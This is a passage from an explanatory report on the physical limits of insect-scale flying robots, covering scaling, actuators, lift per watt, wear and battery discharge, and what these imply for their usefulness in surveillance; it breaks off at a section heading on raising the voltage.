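# Physical limits on autonomy in insect-scale robots and what they imply for surveillance risk

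## What insect-scale robots are and what autonomy requires

An insect-scale robot has roughly the size and mass of an insect, weighing from a few milligrams to about 3 grams. In June 2025, Chinese state television showed a mosquito-like robot, and a student at the military university that developed it recommended it for battlefield reconnaissance (Min, 2025, *China unveils tiny spy drone that looks like a mosquito*). Seventeen months later, a 1.29-gram robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was "still connected to an offboard power source", although it was the first flying robot of this size to steady itself with its own sensors and processor (Zewe, 2026, *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*).

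University laboratories mostly present these machines as tools for peaceful jobs. In a University of Washington (2018) announcement, Sawyer Fuller, an engineer who helped build the early wireless robot RoboFly, imagined a suitcaseful of these robots flying around a building to look for gas leaks. Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues (2026) mention pollination and search-and-rescue in *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot*, the paper on the MIT machine, though their funders include the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force. These robots raise concerns about surveillance because one that can look for a leak or a survivor could in principle also watch a person.

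### Size classes

Small drones have no standard class names. The 18-gram Black Hornet Nano, which several armed forces use for short-range reconnaissance, counts as "micro" in *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (2026), where the word covers nearly any drone under 2 kilograms. It would count as "nano" in *SoK* (2019), a survey of drone security and privacy, where that class runs up to 200 grams. Roboticists need finer distinctions among the smallest drones, and *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* (2025) separates nano-drones of about 50 grams from a "pico" class of 5 grams or less. Three classes are enough for questions about surveillance.

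Insect-scale robots are the lightest. *Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle* (Jafferis, Helbling and colleagues, 2019) describes Harvard's RoboBee X-Wing, which has a wingspan of 3.5 centimetres. It weighs 90 milligrams bare and 259 milligrams with the solar cells and circuitry that let it fly without a wire.

Nano-drones are propeller or flapping-wing aircraft that weigh roughly 7 to 70 grams and already fly on their own batteries. A common research model is the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadcopter (a drone with four propellers) that is about 9 centimetres across and can fly for 7 minutes. *NanoCockpit* (2026) counts 381 publications on the Crazyflie from 2020 to 2024.

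Anything heavier is a larger drone. *SoK* puts the DJI Matrice 600 Pro, for example, in a class of drones that weigh 2 to 20 kilograms and carry payloads of at least half a kilogram. Payload is the mass a robot can carry beyond what it needs to move itself. The X-Wing's payload was about 70 milligrams, roughly one seven-thousandth of that half kilogram.

The distinction between insect-scale robots and nano-drones matters most, because nano-drones already exist as working products. Jafferis and colleagues mention a commercial quadcopter of about 7 grams that flies stably for around five minutes and consumes about 3 watts. Published power figures for insect-scale robots need to be read with care. *Nonlinear System Identification Nano-drone Benchmark* puts the power of pico-class drones at 0.1 watts or less and describes them as still out of reach for widespread adoption. That figure roughly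 fits the X-Wing, which consumed 110 to 120 milliwatts, but the MIT robot's artificial muscles drew far more, 2.04 watts, while it hovered.

### What shrinking changes

When an object shrinks to a tenth of its length in every direction, its surface area falls to a hundredth and its volume to a thousandth. If the material stays the same, its mass also falls to a thousandth, so it has ten times as much surface per gram. In general, area scales as *l*² and mass as *l*³, where *l* is length, so surface per gram scales as 1/*l*. Effects that arise at surfaces therefore become stronger relative to effects that depend on volume or mass, and several of these surface effects hinder small flying machines.

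Jafferis and colleagues point out that as parts shrink, ordinary bearings lose more to friction and electromagnetic motors, the kind used in quadcopters, perform worse. Builders of insect-scale robots therefore replace rotating shafts with flexible hinges. They also often use piezoelectric actuators, ceramic strips that turn electrical energy into motion by bending when a voltage is applied. These strips deliver more power per unit of mass as they get shorter, but they need a high voltage. The X-Wing's solar cells supplied under 5 volts and its actuators needed about 200. The circuit that raised the voltage weighed 91 milligrams, one milligram more than the vehicle.

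A battery also needs a sealed casing, which cannot be made arbitrarily thin, so the casing takes up a larger share of a smaller battery. If a cube-shaped battery has a casing a tenth of a millimetre thick, the casing fills about 6 percent of the volume when the cube is 10 millimetres on a side and about half when it is 1 millimetre on a side. The same tendency holds for the shapes of real cells, and Jafferis and colleagues say this is why sealing material dominates the mass of very small batteries. The off-the-shelf lithium cell they considered weighed more than four times as much as their vehicle.

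Air's viscosity, its resistance to sliding over a surface and over itself, also matters more for small wings. Around an airliner's wing it has little effect except in a thin layer near the skin, because the inertia of the moving air is so much greater. Engineers express the balance between inertia and viscosity as the Reynolds number, which is air density times speed times wing size, divided by viscosity. At the same speed, a wing a tenth as long has a tenth of the Reynolds number, and insect-sized wings are short enough that overcoming viscous drag takes a much larger part of the effort of flying.

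These rules assume that all parts of an object shrink in proportion, but in practice they do not. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) describes an attempt to scale down the body and wings of a robot called AirPulse in proportion. The attempt failed because the weight of the servo motors, control board and battery did not fall as fast as the cubic rule requires. The finished robot weighs no more than a Crazyflie but has a wingspan of about 60 centimetres. It was the lightest of the butterfly-inspired robots with sustained free flight that the paper compared.

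Under the cubic rule, a small increase in a robot's length allows a much larger increase in its mass. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams to their robot and make it 15 to 35 percent larger. These figures are consistent if "larger" means longer, because that increase in length would multiply the robot's mass by about 1.5 to 2.5, and the extra load would multiply it by 1.8 to 2.2. On this estimate, a robot that carried its own battery would still be recognisably insect-sized, but the MIT group has not yet flown one.

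Small size also has advantages. Jafferis and colleagues expect robots of a few hundred milligrams to be highly manoeuvrable, and robots this light carry so little kinetic energy that a collision does little harm to the robot or whatever it hits. But the same quickness makes them hard to keep upright, because a light body tips over faster than a heavy one and leaves the controller less time to respond.

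### Three kinds of autonomy

For a flying robot, "autonomous" can refer to at least three properties, and a machine can have one without the others.

Power autonomy means operating without a wire or beam that supplies energy from outside, so a wireless robot does not necessarily have it. RoboFly flew without a wire in 2018, powered by a laser aimed at an 8-milligram solar cell. The Economist's *The world's lightest wireless flying machine lifts off* reported that the laser could not track the robot, which dropped to the bench as soon as it left the beam. The X-Wing flew under a lamp about three times as bright as full sunlight, and neither machine could have flown on an ordinary sunny day.

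Sensing and computing autonomy means staying stable using only onboard sensors and processing. Most insect-scale robots lack it and depend on motion capture, in which laboratory cameras track the robot and a computer uses its position to calculate the next wing strokes. According to Hsiao and colleagues, dependence on outside sensing, computing and energy confines most of these robots to a flight space less than 50 centimetres on a side. Before their own robot, the smallest machine to fly without such help was an 18-gram quadcopter. The X-Wing avoided the problem by having no active control. Both of its actuators received the same signal, so it could not correct a lean, and its builders relied on careful balancing to keep it upright.

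Power is part of the difficulty, because flight uses nearly all of it. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), a review, reports that the motors of a nano-drone weighing about 30 grams use 95 to 96 percent of its 7 to 10 watts. It puts the power available for sensing and processing at 300 milliwatts at most, and often below 100. The MIT robot's electronics ran on 120 milliwatts.

Mission autonomy means choosing where to go and what to do without a human operator, and the MIT robot does not have it. In its best-known flight, which lasted 30 seconds and took place outside the motion-capture arena, a person with a joystick directed it around some obstacles and onto a sunflower. A desktop computer ran the control software for that flight. The onboard chip ran it only in a 10-second hover and a 7-second shuttle between two points. Hsiao and colleagues think that a planning program making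 one or two decisions a second could replace the operator and would fit on the same chip. This is plausible because much of the chip sits idle, but they have not tried it.

Press reports often merge the three. MIT's own announcement avoided this by mentioning the outside power source and quoting Kevin Chen, one of the senior researchers, who called the robot "sensory and compute autonomous". Within three weeks, *El MIT creó el primer insecto robot que vuela de manera autónoma* (2026), published by the Argentine outlet Perfil, described it as the first robot insect that flies autonomously. The article also gave the robot's weight as 244 milligrams, which is the weight of the electronics package alone. Posch's *Building A Self-Contained Paperclip-Weight Flying Robot* (2026) calls the robot self-contained in its headline, although its drive voltage arrives by wire.

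OECD's *China Develops AI-Enabled Mosquito-Sized Military Drone* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the mosquito-like robot even more generously, crediting it with "AI for autonomous navigation and surveillance". Min's account of the same broadcast describes a related prototype controlled by a smartphone and gives no details of what data the robot can collect. For such headlines, it helps to ask where the robot gets its energy during flight, where its sensors and processor are, and who chooses its destination.

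### The five steps of a surveillance task

Besides flying, a surveillance robot has to reach its target location, stay there, record something useful, get the data out and avoid notice.

To reach its target, a robot needs enough range and some way of coping with walls, doorways and wind. The MIT robot covered 1.2 metres in its 30-second flight to the sunflower. At its top speed in other tests, 68 centimetres a second, a 100-metre trip would take almost two and a half minutes, several times longer than any flight in the paper. A robot powered through a wire or by a fixed lamp could not make the trip, so this step requires power autonomy. It also requires sensing and computing autonomy, because there would be no motion-capture cameras along the route. A human pilot can substitute for mission autonomy as long as a radio link holds.

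Staying there depends on endurance. A conversation or meeting may last an hour, but a Crazyflie can fly for only 7 minutes, including travel. A robot can avoid most of this limit by landing and stopping its wings, but it has to find a perch with a view.

How detailed a recording must be depends on its purpose. A blurred shape may be enough to show that a room is occupied, but recognising a face or following speech requires a much better camera or microphone. The sensors a robot uses to fly are not necessarily suitable for such recordings. One of the MIT robot's sensors forms a coarse image, but it points at the floor and measures optical flow, the apparent motion of the scene below, from which the robot estimates its speed. Hsiao and colleagues list a small camera for navigation among future additions. The chip's memory held 15.6 seconds of flight data.

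A robot can deliver its data either by transmitting it or by carrying it home. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026) describes the drawbacks of having a nano-drone send its data to a base station for processing. Delays in the link keep the drone within a few tens of metres, noise corrupts the data, outsiders can intercept the images or block the connection, and the transmitter draws significant power. The distance limit applies to drones that wait for the base station's answer before they act. A drone that flies itself and only reports back can go farther. For example, the Black Hornet 4, a palm-sized Norwegian military model, has a radio range of up to 2 kilometres, according to the news site DroneXL.

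Small size helps a robot most directly in avoiding notice. The experts Min cites expect conventional radar to have trouble detecting something as small as a mosquito. But people might still see or hear the robot. The MIT robot beats its wings 330 times a second, a frequency well within human hearing and close to the E above middle C. Whether anyone in the room would notice the sound depends on its loudness, their distance from the robot and the background noise. A radio signal or a bright lamp overhead can also reveal a robot.

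A robot must complete all five steps in the same outing, within the same limits on mass and power. A larger battery lets it stay longer but makes it heavier, so it needs more power to hover, and a stronger transmitter uses energy that would otherwise keep it in the air. Success at one step is therefore little evidence that a robot can do the whole task unless the same machine has also managed the others. The Black Hornet, a hand-sized drone, does enough of this for armies to buy it. The following sections use experimental results to assess whether robots a tenth or a hundredth of its mass can do each step.

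## Why staying in the air costs so much power at small size

Hovering robots and insects both use energy every second just to stay in place. *Energetics of Flapping-Wing Robotic Insects*, a 2010 paper by Karpelson, Whitney and colleagues, analyzes what a robotic fly would need to carry its own power. It puts an insect's energy use in flight at 50 to 100 times its use at rest.

### Pushing air down

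A hovering machine stays up by pushing air down. Its lift equals the mass of air it moves each second multiplied by the speed it gives that air, so it can support the same weight by moving a lot of air slowly or a little air fast. Moving a lot of air slowly takes less power. If the air leaves at twice the speed, the machine needs to move only half as much of it, but each gram carries away four times the energy, so the power doubles.

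Helicopter engineers express this as a formula. If the wings or rotor push air of density *ρ* down evenly through an area *A* at speed *v*, the lift is *L* = 2*ρAv*² and the minimum power is *P* = *Lv*. Eliminating *v* gives *P* = *L*¹·⁵/√(2*ρA*). A 1-gram flyer pushing air down through a circle 4 centimetres across has to move it at about 1.8 metres a second, which takes at least 18 milliwatts. With a circle 20 centimetres across, the speed and the power both fall to a fifth.

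By this formula, the minimum power per gram drops to about a third at a tenth of the length, because weight falls faster than wing area. Real insect-scale robots use far more than the minimum. *Acrobatics at the insect-scale* (Kim, Hsiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a 750-milligram robot from MIT that measures 4 by 4 centimetres. By the formula, it could hover on about 10 milliwatts, but at the lift per watt that the group measured, it needs about 780. Even if its wings push air through only a quarter of the 4-centimetre square, the minimum is just 20 milliwatts. Nearly all the power therefore goes into drag on the wings and losses in the artificial muscles that move them.

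### Why very small flyers flap

A fixed wing produces lift only while it moves forward through the air. A glider keeps moving by losing height, so it cannot stay over one spot, and the extra viscous drag on a small wing makes its descent steeper. Small flyers are also slow, with flight speeds comparable to those of wind gusts, as Shyy, Kang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Aerodynamics, sensing and control of insect-scale flapping-wing flight*. A gust from behind could therefore remove much of the airflow that a fixed wing depends on. A flapping wing can move fast while the body stays still. Some insects, such as dragonflies, both glide and hover.

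Propellers also move while the body stays still, and small quadcopters fly well with them. But propellers need rotary motors and bearings, which work badly at insect size.

In the usual pattern of hovering, the wings sweep back and forth in a roughly horizontal plane and meet the air at a steep angle, 45 degrees at mid-stroke in the model that Karpelson and colleagues used. At that angle, air would separate from the upper surface of an aeroplane wing, and the wing would stall, losing most of its lift. On a flapping wing, the air separates at the front edge and rolls up into a vortex, a spinning tube of air with low pressure inside. The vortex stays close above the wing during the sweep and adds lift, an effect known as delayed stall.

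At the end of each sweep the wing flips over, so that the same edge leads on the way back. Shyy and colleagues explain that a flip shortly before the reversal adds lift, while a late one reduces it. The returning wing then runs into air that it has just set in motion, which can give it another brief push. In the MIT robots, the muscles drive only the sweep, and the wing tilts passively on a flexible hinge. At 330 beats a second, the wing flips 660 times a second.

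The helicopter formula ignores all of this, so it gives a useful lower limit on power but predicts the actual figure poorly. The airflow also changes with size. The Reynolds number is about 6,000 for a hawkmoth, 120 for a fruit fly and 10 for a thrips, an insect about a millimetre long. The front-edge vortex is an intense cone on a hawkmoth's wing but a uniform cylinder on a thrips's, so a wing design that works at one size may work less well at another.

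### What extra weight costs

To see how power depends on weight, Karpelson and colleagues computed the forces on wings of one fixed shape for many combinations of robot mass, up to about a gram, and flapping frequency. The power that the wings need followed a simple rule:

*P* ∝ *f*⁰·⁵ *L*¹·²⁵

Here *f* is the flapping frequency, *L* is the lift and ∝ means "is proportional to". A short calculation gives the same exponents. A wing of length *R* moves at a speed proportional to *fR*. Lift is proportional to wing area times speed squared, which is *R*² × (*fR*)², or *f*²*R*⁴, so a robot that needs lift *L* must have wings with a length proportional to *L*⁰·²⁵/*f*⁰·⁵. Power is drag times speed. If drag is proportional to lift, power is proportional to *L* × *fR*, and substituting the wing length gives the rule. Wing area, proportional to *R*², is then proportional to *L*⁰·⁵/*f*, which also matches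 their result.

At a fixed frequency, then, doubling the lift multiplies the power by 2.4 and requires wings with 41 percent more area. Flapping more slowly saves power but requires larger wings. At half the frequency, the same lift takes 29 percent less power and twice the wing area. Power rises most steeply when an existing robot has to carry more without larger wings. Its wings must move faster, so power grows as *L*¹·⁵, and twice the lift takes 2.8 times the power.

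The MIT robot weighs 1.29 grams, and its makers expect a battery and power electronics to add 1 to 1.5 grams. By this rule, the added weight would raise the aerodynamic power by a factor of 2.1 to 2.6, even with wings enlarged to suit. If the muscles' power consumption rose in proportion, it would go from 2.04 watts to between 4.2 and 5.4 watts. This estimate is rough because the robot is already heavier than those in the model.

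The robot also could not carry that load and still fly well. Its four wing modules each produce up to 600 milligrams of lift, for a total of 2.4 grams. Hsiao and colleagues think a robot needs a lift-to-weight ratio (maximum lift divided by the robot's weight) of at least 1.3 to follow a path accurately, because a robot that uses all its lift to hover has none left for correcting errors or turning. That limits the present design to a total weight of about 1.85 grams, which leaves 0.56 grams for new parts. The robot would therefore need bigger muscles as well as a battery.

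Bigger muscles may need more power than the rule predicts, because the rule covers only the power that reaches the wings. It predicts that this power doubles from the 750-milligram robot to the 1.29-gram one at the same frequency. The electrical power rose by a factor of about 2.6, although the measurements for the two robots come from different kinds of test.

### Actuators

An actuator turns electrical energy into motion, and at insect size every available type has a serious weakness.

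Quadcopters use electromagnetic motors, in which a magnet pushes on a coil carrying current. The current also heats the wire. In a motor a tenth as wide that turns at the same rate, the coils pass the magnets at a tenth of the speed, so each gram of motor does much less useful work for the same heat. Spinning the motor faster makes up for some of this but increases bearing friction and the need for gears. Kim and colleagues consider rotary propulsion infeasible at the scale of their robot for lack of efficient motors. A 7-gram quadcopter still flies on electromagnetic motors, so the limit is not far below existing products.

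Piezoelectric strips need no bearings. They bend slightly, and a linkage with flexible polymer joints enlarges that movement into a wing stroke. Karpelson and colleagues put the efficiency of such joints above 90 percent. The strips also waste little power. In the RoboBee X-Wing they consumed 26 to 35 milliwatts, about a quarter of the 110 to 120 milliwatts that the drive circuit drew from the solar cells. Much of the rest went into charging the strips and was not recovered when the circuit discharged them. Jafferis and colleagues expect that an extra diode would make some of that energy recoverable. However, the strips need about 200 volts and are brittle. After long use the flexible joints soften, the wings no longer resonate at the frequency of the drive signal, and the ceramic cracks.

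Dielectric elastomer actuators are soft artificial muscles. A thin rubbery film lies between two flexible electrodes, and a high voltage pulls the electrodes together, which makes the film thinner and longer. MIT's flying robots use small cylinders of this material, each 5 millimetres long and 5.8 millimetres across in the 750-milligram robot. The muscles survive knocks, and engineers can get more force by making them bigger. For the 1.29-gram robot, MIT made the muscle and the transmission ratio of its linkage 1.5 times as large, and each module lifted 46 percent more.

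Such a muscle responds to voltage divided by film thickness, so the voltage it needs depends on how thin the layers can be made. *Giving bug-like bots a boost*, an announcement from MIT's electrical engineering department, describes a 20-layer muscle that ran on less than 500 volts. The muscles in the 2025 robot needed between 1,720 and 1,850 volts in its longest flight.

High voltage also means that a lot of energy moves in and out of the muscles. The formula that Jafferis and colleagues apply to their own strips gives a rate of roughly 6 watts for charging and discharging the four muscles of the 2025 robot, several times what the muscles consume. Laboratory amplifiers currently handle this. An onboard circuit that could not recover most of the energy would need much more power than the published consumption figures indicate.

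Electrostatic motors use the attraction between charged plates to produce rotation. They need very little current, so their wires stay cool and they can be efficient even when they turn slowly. But the forces are weak unless the voltage reaches thousands of volts, and sparks across the narrow gaps between the plates limit how high the voltage can go. The best-known example is CoulombFly, a 4.2-gram craft with a rotor 20 centimetres across, which flew on sunlight in 2024.

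### Lift per watt

The lift-to-power ratio, in grams of lift per watt consumed, allows comparison between the machines, although published figures differ in what they count as power consumed. Jafferis and colleagues give the figures for the X-Wing and the 7-gram quadcopter, and the table adds a typical nano-drone of about 30 grams.

| Machine | Mass (g) | Power (W) | Lift per watt (g/W) | What the power figure covers |
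|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical nano-drone | about 30 | 7–10 | 3.0–4.3 (computed) | whole aircraft |
| Small commercial quadcopter | 7 | 3 | 2.3 | whole aircraft |
| CoulombFly | 4.2 | 0.14 (computed) | 30.7 | motor and rotor only |
| MIT robot, 2026 | 1.29 | 2.04 | 0.63 (computed) | artificial muscles only |
| MIT robot, 2025 | 0.75 | 0.78 (computed) | 0.96 | robot, without offboard amplifiers |
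| RoboBee X-Wing | 0.26 | 0.11–0.12 | 2.4 | actuators and drive circuit |

The X-Wing lifts about as much per watt as a quadcopter 27 times its weight, even with the losses in its electronics included. (This figure uses the 290 milligrams it lifted under test conditions, slightly more than it weighs.) Flight at a quarter of a gram therefore does not have to be less efficient than flight at 7 grams. The MIT robots do much worse. Kim and colleagues say that theirs is about five times less efficient than piezoelectric flyers. Per watt used by the actuators alone, the X-Wing lifts at least 8 grams, about 13 times as much as the 2026 MIT robot. The MIT group has accepted this inefficiency in return for toughness and payload. That is reasonable while the power comes through a wire, but the inefficiency will matter a great deal once the robot has to carry its own supply.

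CoulombFly's ratio is far above the others, partly because its rotor is wide. The helicopter formula predicts that the 7-gram quadcopter, about 5 centimetres across, needs roughly five times as much power per gram as CoulombFly. The actual gap is thirteenfold, so the rest must come from the motor and blades and from the converter losses that CoulombFly's figure leaves out. The formula accounts for a factor of only 1.4 between CoulombFly and the X-Wing, because the X-Wing's wings support so little weight.

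CoulombFly's efficiency depends on a large rotor. The craft weighs less than a sixth as much as a Crazyflie, but it is more than twice as wide. A rotor of that size would be easy to notice in a room and would not fit through a small gap. With a rotor 4 centimetres across, the same craft would need at least five times the power to hover.

Jafferis and colleagues made a milder version of this trade by giving their X-Wing four wings, where earlier Harvard robots had two, so that a larger area could move more slowly. Doubling the wing area should save about 29 percent of the power under Karpelson's rule. The extra wings raised efficiency by up to 29 percent, which is a power saving of up to about 22 percent. The team calculated that without this and other improvements, the robot would have needed light five to seven times as bright as full sunlight.

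Press reports more often quote the lift-to-weight ratio, which can mislead because it shows only how much a robot could carry for a moment. The ratio is 4.1 for the X-Wing without its solar cells and circuit, and 3.7 in MIT's announcement of the 20-layer muscle. How long a robot could stay up depends on its lift per watt and its energy supply.

### Wear and collisions

Even with unlimited power, an insect-scale robot would not stay up for long, because its parts wear out. Most robots under a gram have flown for less than 10 seconds at a time. MIT EECS reported a 20-second hover, which Kevin Chen, who leads the MIT work, called the longest yet by a robot of that weight. Kim and colleagues later reached 1,000 seconds, almost 17 minutes, with a robot powered through a wire and guided by motion-capture cameras.

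Wing hinges had been the weakest part. When the group ran an older hinge on a test stand, the wing's motion became irregular after about 200 seconds. A crack then spread, and the hinge tore completely within four wingbeats, which in flight would cause a sudden loss of lift. The new hinge runs the whole length of the wing, which lowered peak stress more than 1,000-fold in simulations. It showed no damage after 1,000 seconds on the stand and 1,500 seconds in the air.

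The redesign used larger wings with a smaller sweep to spare the joints, but the muscles then had to stretch further and needed a higher voltage. During the 1,000-second flight, one muscle's drive voltage had to rise by 7.6 percent to keep the robot up, and the muscle did not recover after it cooled. The muscles in an earlier robot, which ran at lower voltage, lost only 2 percent of their performance after 2 million beats, six times as many as in the long flight.

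The group flew the robot for a little over 1,550 seconds in total before replacing muscles. They estimate that it lasts a hundredth to a thousandth as long as larger flying robots, and that a better balance between joints and muscles could make flights two to five times as long. Resilin, the elastic protein in insects' wing hinges, lasts for about 300 million cycles, compared with 300,000 for the plastic film in the robots. At 330 beats a second, the resilin would last ten and a half days and the film 15 minutes. Even a robot powered through a wire could therefore not hover through an hour-long meeting without a large improvement in its muscles.

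Greater durability also let the group test the robot more thoroughly and tune its controller. With a lift-to-weight ratio of 2.2, it could turn two somersaults in 0.17 seconds and recover, losing about 6 centimetres of height. It followed paths at about 30 centimetres a second and usually stayed within about a centimetre of the intended line. These results depended on outside cameras that measured the robot's position 400 times a second.

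A robot that works indoors will also hit things, though low mass and soft parts help it withstand the impact. When Kim and colleagues held a stick against a flapping wing and then took the stick away, the wing resumed its normal stroke within four beats. In September 2026, *Built to Take a Hit* (Owens, 2026) announced a butterfly-sized robot, developed partly at the University of California, Davis, that recovers from collisions and crushing. *Waży tyle co nic, dostał packą i poleciał dalej* (Łysoń, 2026), a Polish report on the experiments, gives its weight as 185 milligrams.

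The robot's actuator is a thin layer of ferroelectric polymer that changes shape in an electric field and drives the wings directly, without gears. The cone-shaped wings partly fold on one half of the stroke and open on the other, and the difference in air resistance produces the lift. The robot lifted three times its own weight and climbed at about 0.4 metres a second. It could still fly after the researchers hit it with a fly swatter and pressed it flat under roughly 2 kilograms, about 11,000 times its own mass.

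The robot still receives power through wires and has no complete flight control system. Łysoń notes that the tests also provide little evidence about wear over millions of wingbeats or the effects of heat and dirt. There is now a convincing way to make a robot this size survive a fly swatter, but not yet one to make it last for hours.

### Parts that do not shrink with the wings

Better wings and muscles help only if a robot's other parts are light enough, and those parts are often harder to shrink. The builders of AirPulse, a butterfly-inspired robot, started from a prototype of about 50 grams. Reducing every length to about 0.7 of the original should have brought the mass down to 17.2 grams, but the finished robot weighs 26. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* uses the term "component-level scaling floor" for the limit imposed by the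 servos, control board and battery. The floor is specific to the parts the builders chose, and lighter servos or batteries would lower it.

The robot kept very large wings to hold up the extra weight. They make up 38 percent of its mass, compared with typically 1 to 5 percent for an insect, and heavier wings take more energy to flap. The large wings also give it less weight per square centimetre of wing than the three other butterfly-like robots in the paper's comparison.

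Below a gram, builders replace servos with piezoelectric strips or soft muscles, but other parts remain hard to shrink. Karpelson and colleagues set aside 20 milligrams in their model of a robotic fly for parts whose mass doesn't change with the robot's size. That is 15 percent of a 135-milligram robot, the size at which their model gave the longest flights, but would be only 2 percent of a 1-gram robot. The smallest robots therefore have the least mass to spare for a camera or radio.

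## How much energy a small robot can carry or receive

A small robot's battery holds little energy and can release it only at a limited rate. For the MIT robot, the rate is the harder limit. Power from outside removes both limits, but then the robot can fly only where someone supplies the power or the sun is strong enough.

### The flight-time equation

To estimate how long a robot can hover, Karpelson and colleagues divide the energy that reaches the wings by the power the wings need:

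*t* = *E* × *η*ₑ × *η*ₐ × *η*ₘ / *P*

Here *E* is the energy in the battery, *P* is the aerodynamic power, and the three *η* terms are the efficiencies of the power electronics, the actuator and the mechanical transmission, each the fraction of energy that gets through. Because the efficiencies multiply, moderate losses at each stage produce a large total loss. With efficiencies of 70, 50 and 90 percent, less than a third of the battery's energy reaches the air.

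The group used the best component values of 2010, including some improvements they expected but had not yet achieved, to search for the robot design that would fly longest. The best design weighed 135 milligrams and beat its wings 146 times a second. The battery and the actuators each made up 30 percent of the mass, and the airframe, electronics and other parts made up the rest. At 450 joules per gram, the 40-milligram battery held about 18 joules, enough for about 18 seconds of flight.

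The robot in the model drains its 18-joule battery so fast that most of the energy never comes out. It therefore uses less than the 1 watt implied by dividing 18 joules by 18 seconds. One watt seems far too much for such a light machine, since the RoboBee X-Wing weighs almost twice as much and flies on 0.11 to 0.12 watts.

### Why the discharge rate matters

A battery's C-rate measures how fast it drains relative to its capacity. At 1C a full battery would empty in an hour, and at 30C in two minutes. Fast discharge wastes energy inside the cell and lowers its voltage, so less of the rated capacity is usable. Karpelson and colleagues assumed that usable capacity falls linearly from the full amount at 1C to zero at 30C. They based this on lithium-polymer cells whose maker advertised discharge rates of 10 to 20C continuously and 20 to 40C in bursts of under five seconds. They caution that the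 decline may not be linear in real cells.

The robot draws about 133 milliwatts. Its 18-second flight implies that the model's battery discharges at about 26C and delivers only 13 percent of its rated energy. If the battery delivered all of its rated energy, the same robot would fly for more than two minutes.

Small improvements have large effects this close to the limit. If the robot needed half the power, its battery would run at 13C and deliver 58 percent of its energy. The flight would then last about 160 seconds, almost nine times as long.

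Specific power, the watts each gram of battery can deliver, is another way to express the discharge limit. For a cell that stores 450 joules per gram, 1C is 0.125 watts per gram and 30C is 3.75 watts per gram. The small commercial lithium-ion cells that Jafferis and colleagues considered in 2019 were rated at about 1.2 watts per gram, and similar cells had delivered a little over 3 in other small robots.

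A battery's specific energy divided by its specific power is the shortest time in which it can discharge. At 450 joules per gram, that is about six minutes for a cell limited to 1.2 watts per gram and two and a half minutes for one limited to 3. A robot that would drain its battery in one minute of flight needs more power than either cell can deliver, so it cannot take off.

This helps explain why small battery-powered aircraft tend to fly for several minutes. An aircraft that can take off within its battery's rating has enough energy for about six minutes of flight, minus whatever the fast discharge wastes. The 7-gram quadcopter mentioned earlier flies for about five minutes and the Crazyflie for seven. PetaPixel's *Scientists Develop Solar-Powered Drone Weighing Less Than a Nickel* (2024) puts the usual limit for aircraft under 10 grams at less than 10 minutes.

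In the 2010 model, better efficiency helps more than better batteries. Wings that need less power can work with a lighter actuator and lighter electronics, so the robot can carry a larger battery. Efficient electronics matter as much as efficient wings because so much energy moves in and out of the piezoelectric strips with each stroke.

A more efficient part may also be heavier, and Karpelson and colleagues give a rule for whether it is worth its weight. If the robot's total mass stays the same, battery mass multiplied by overall efficiency must not fall. In a robot with a 0.75-gram battery and a 70 percent efficient voltage converter, an 80 percent efficient replacement could weigh up to 94 milligrams more, about the weight of the X-Wing's entire circuit, before the smaller battery cancelled the gain.

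### A battery for the MIT robot

The muscles of the 1.29-gram MIT robot draw 2.04 watts. The following estimate assumes a finished robot of 2.5 grams, within the range Hsiao and colleagues expect, with a 0.75-gram battery. That leaves 0.46 grams for electronics and bigger muscles. The estimate also assumes that the muscles' power draw rises in proportion to the robot's weight, that the battery stores 450 joules per gram, and that the converter is 70 percent efficient, as in the 2010 model. It ignores the 0.12 watts for the sensors and processor.

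The muscles would then need 3.95 watts, and the battery would have to supply 5.6 watts. Its 338 joules would last 60 seconds, but only if each gram of battery could deliver 7.5 watts. That is six times the rating of the 2019 cells and about two and a half times what such cells had demonstrated. This discharge rate, 60C, is twice the rate at which the battery in the 2010 model delivers no energy.

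The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. All the rows are estimates for a 2.5-gram robot with a 0.75-gram battery.

| Assumption | Power from battery (W) | Per gram of battery (W/g) | Time to use the stored energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle power in proportion to weight, converter 70% efficient | 5.6 | 7.5 | 60 s |
| Same, but muscle power follows Karpelson's rule for lift | 6.7 | 8.9 | 51 s |
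| Muscle power in proportion to weight, converter as efficient as the X-Wing's (28%) | 14.1 | 18.8 | 24 s |
| Lift per watt of the whole robot equal to the X-Wing's | 1.0 | 1.4 | 324 s |

A larger battery would not solve the problem. The robot needs about 2.3 watts from the supply for each gram of its total weight, but the battery is rated for only 1.2 watts per gram, so even a robot made entirely of battery would not have enough power. With cells that delivered 3 watts per gram, the battery would have to make up three-quarters of the robot's weight, but the muscles and other flight hardware make up 81 percent of the current robot.

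A battery that only stored more energy would not solve this problem either. The best large lithium-ion cells now hold roughly twice as much energy per gram as the estimate assumes, which would extend the 60 seconds to two minutes, but the battery would still have to deliver 7.5 watts per gram. High-energy cells also tend to tolerate fast discharge less well.

The required rate is physically possible. Makers of battery packs for racing drones advertise comparable rates, though these figures are often optimistic and the packs weigh tens or hundreds of grams. A cell weighing less than a gram has to reach the same rate with a larger share of its mass in casing.

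The last row of the table shows the most promising change, a 2.5-gram robot that lifts as much per watt as the X-Wing. It would need only 1.4 watts from each gram of battery, close to what ordinary small cells can supply. It would have energy for more than five minutes, or about three and a half if its battery lost capacity as in the 2010 model. But piezoelectric strips are hard to scale up to that weight because, as Hsiao and colleagues point out, the strips' thickness is fixed, so the area of material grows disproportionately as the robot gets bigger. MIT's soft muscles are easy to scale up, but they waste power.

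The obstacle for the X-Wing is the size of the cell. A 60-milligram battery in place of its solar array would need to deliver about 1.9 watts per gram. If it performed as well per gram as larger cells, it would hold enough energy for four minutes, or two under the 2010 discharge model. The lightest flapping robots have muscles efficient enough to run on a battery, but Jafferis and colleagues found that custom-made lithium-ion cells under 100 milligrams had not yet been shown to deliver enough power.

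### Raising the voltage

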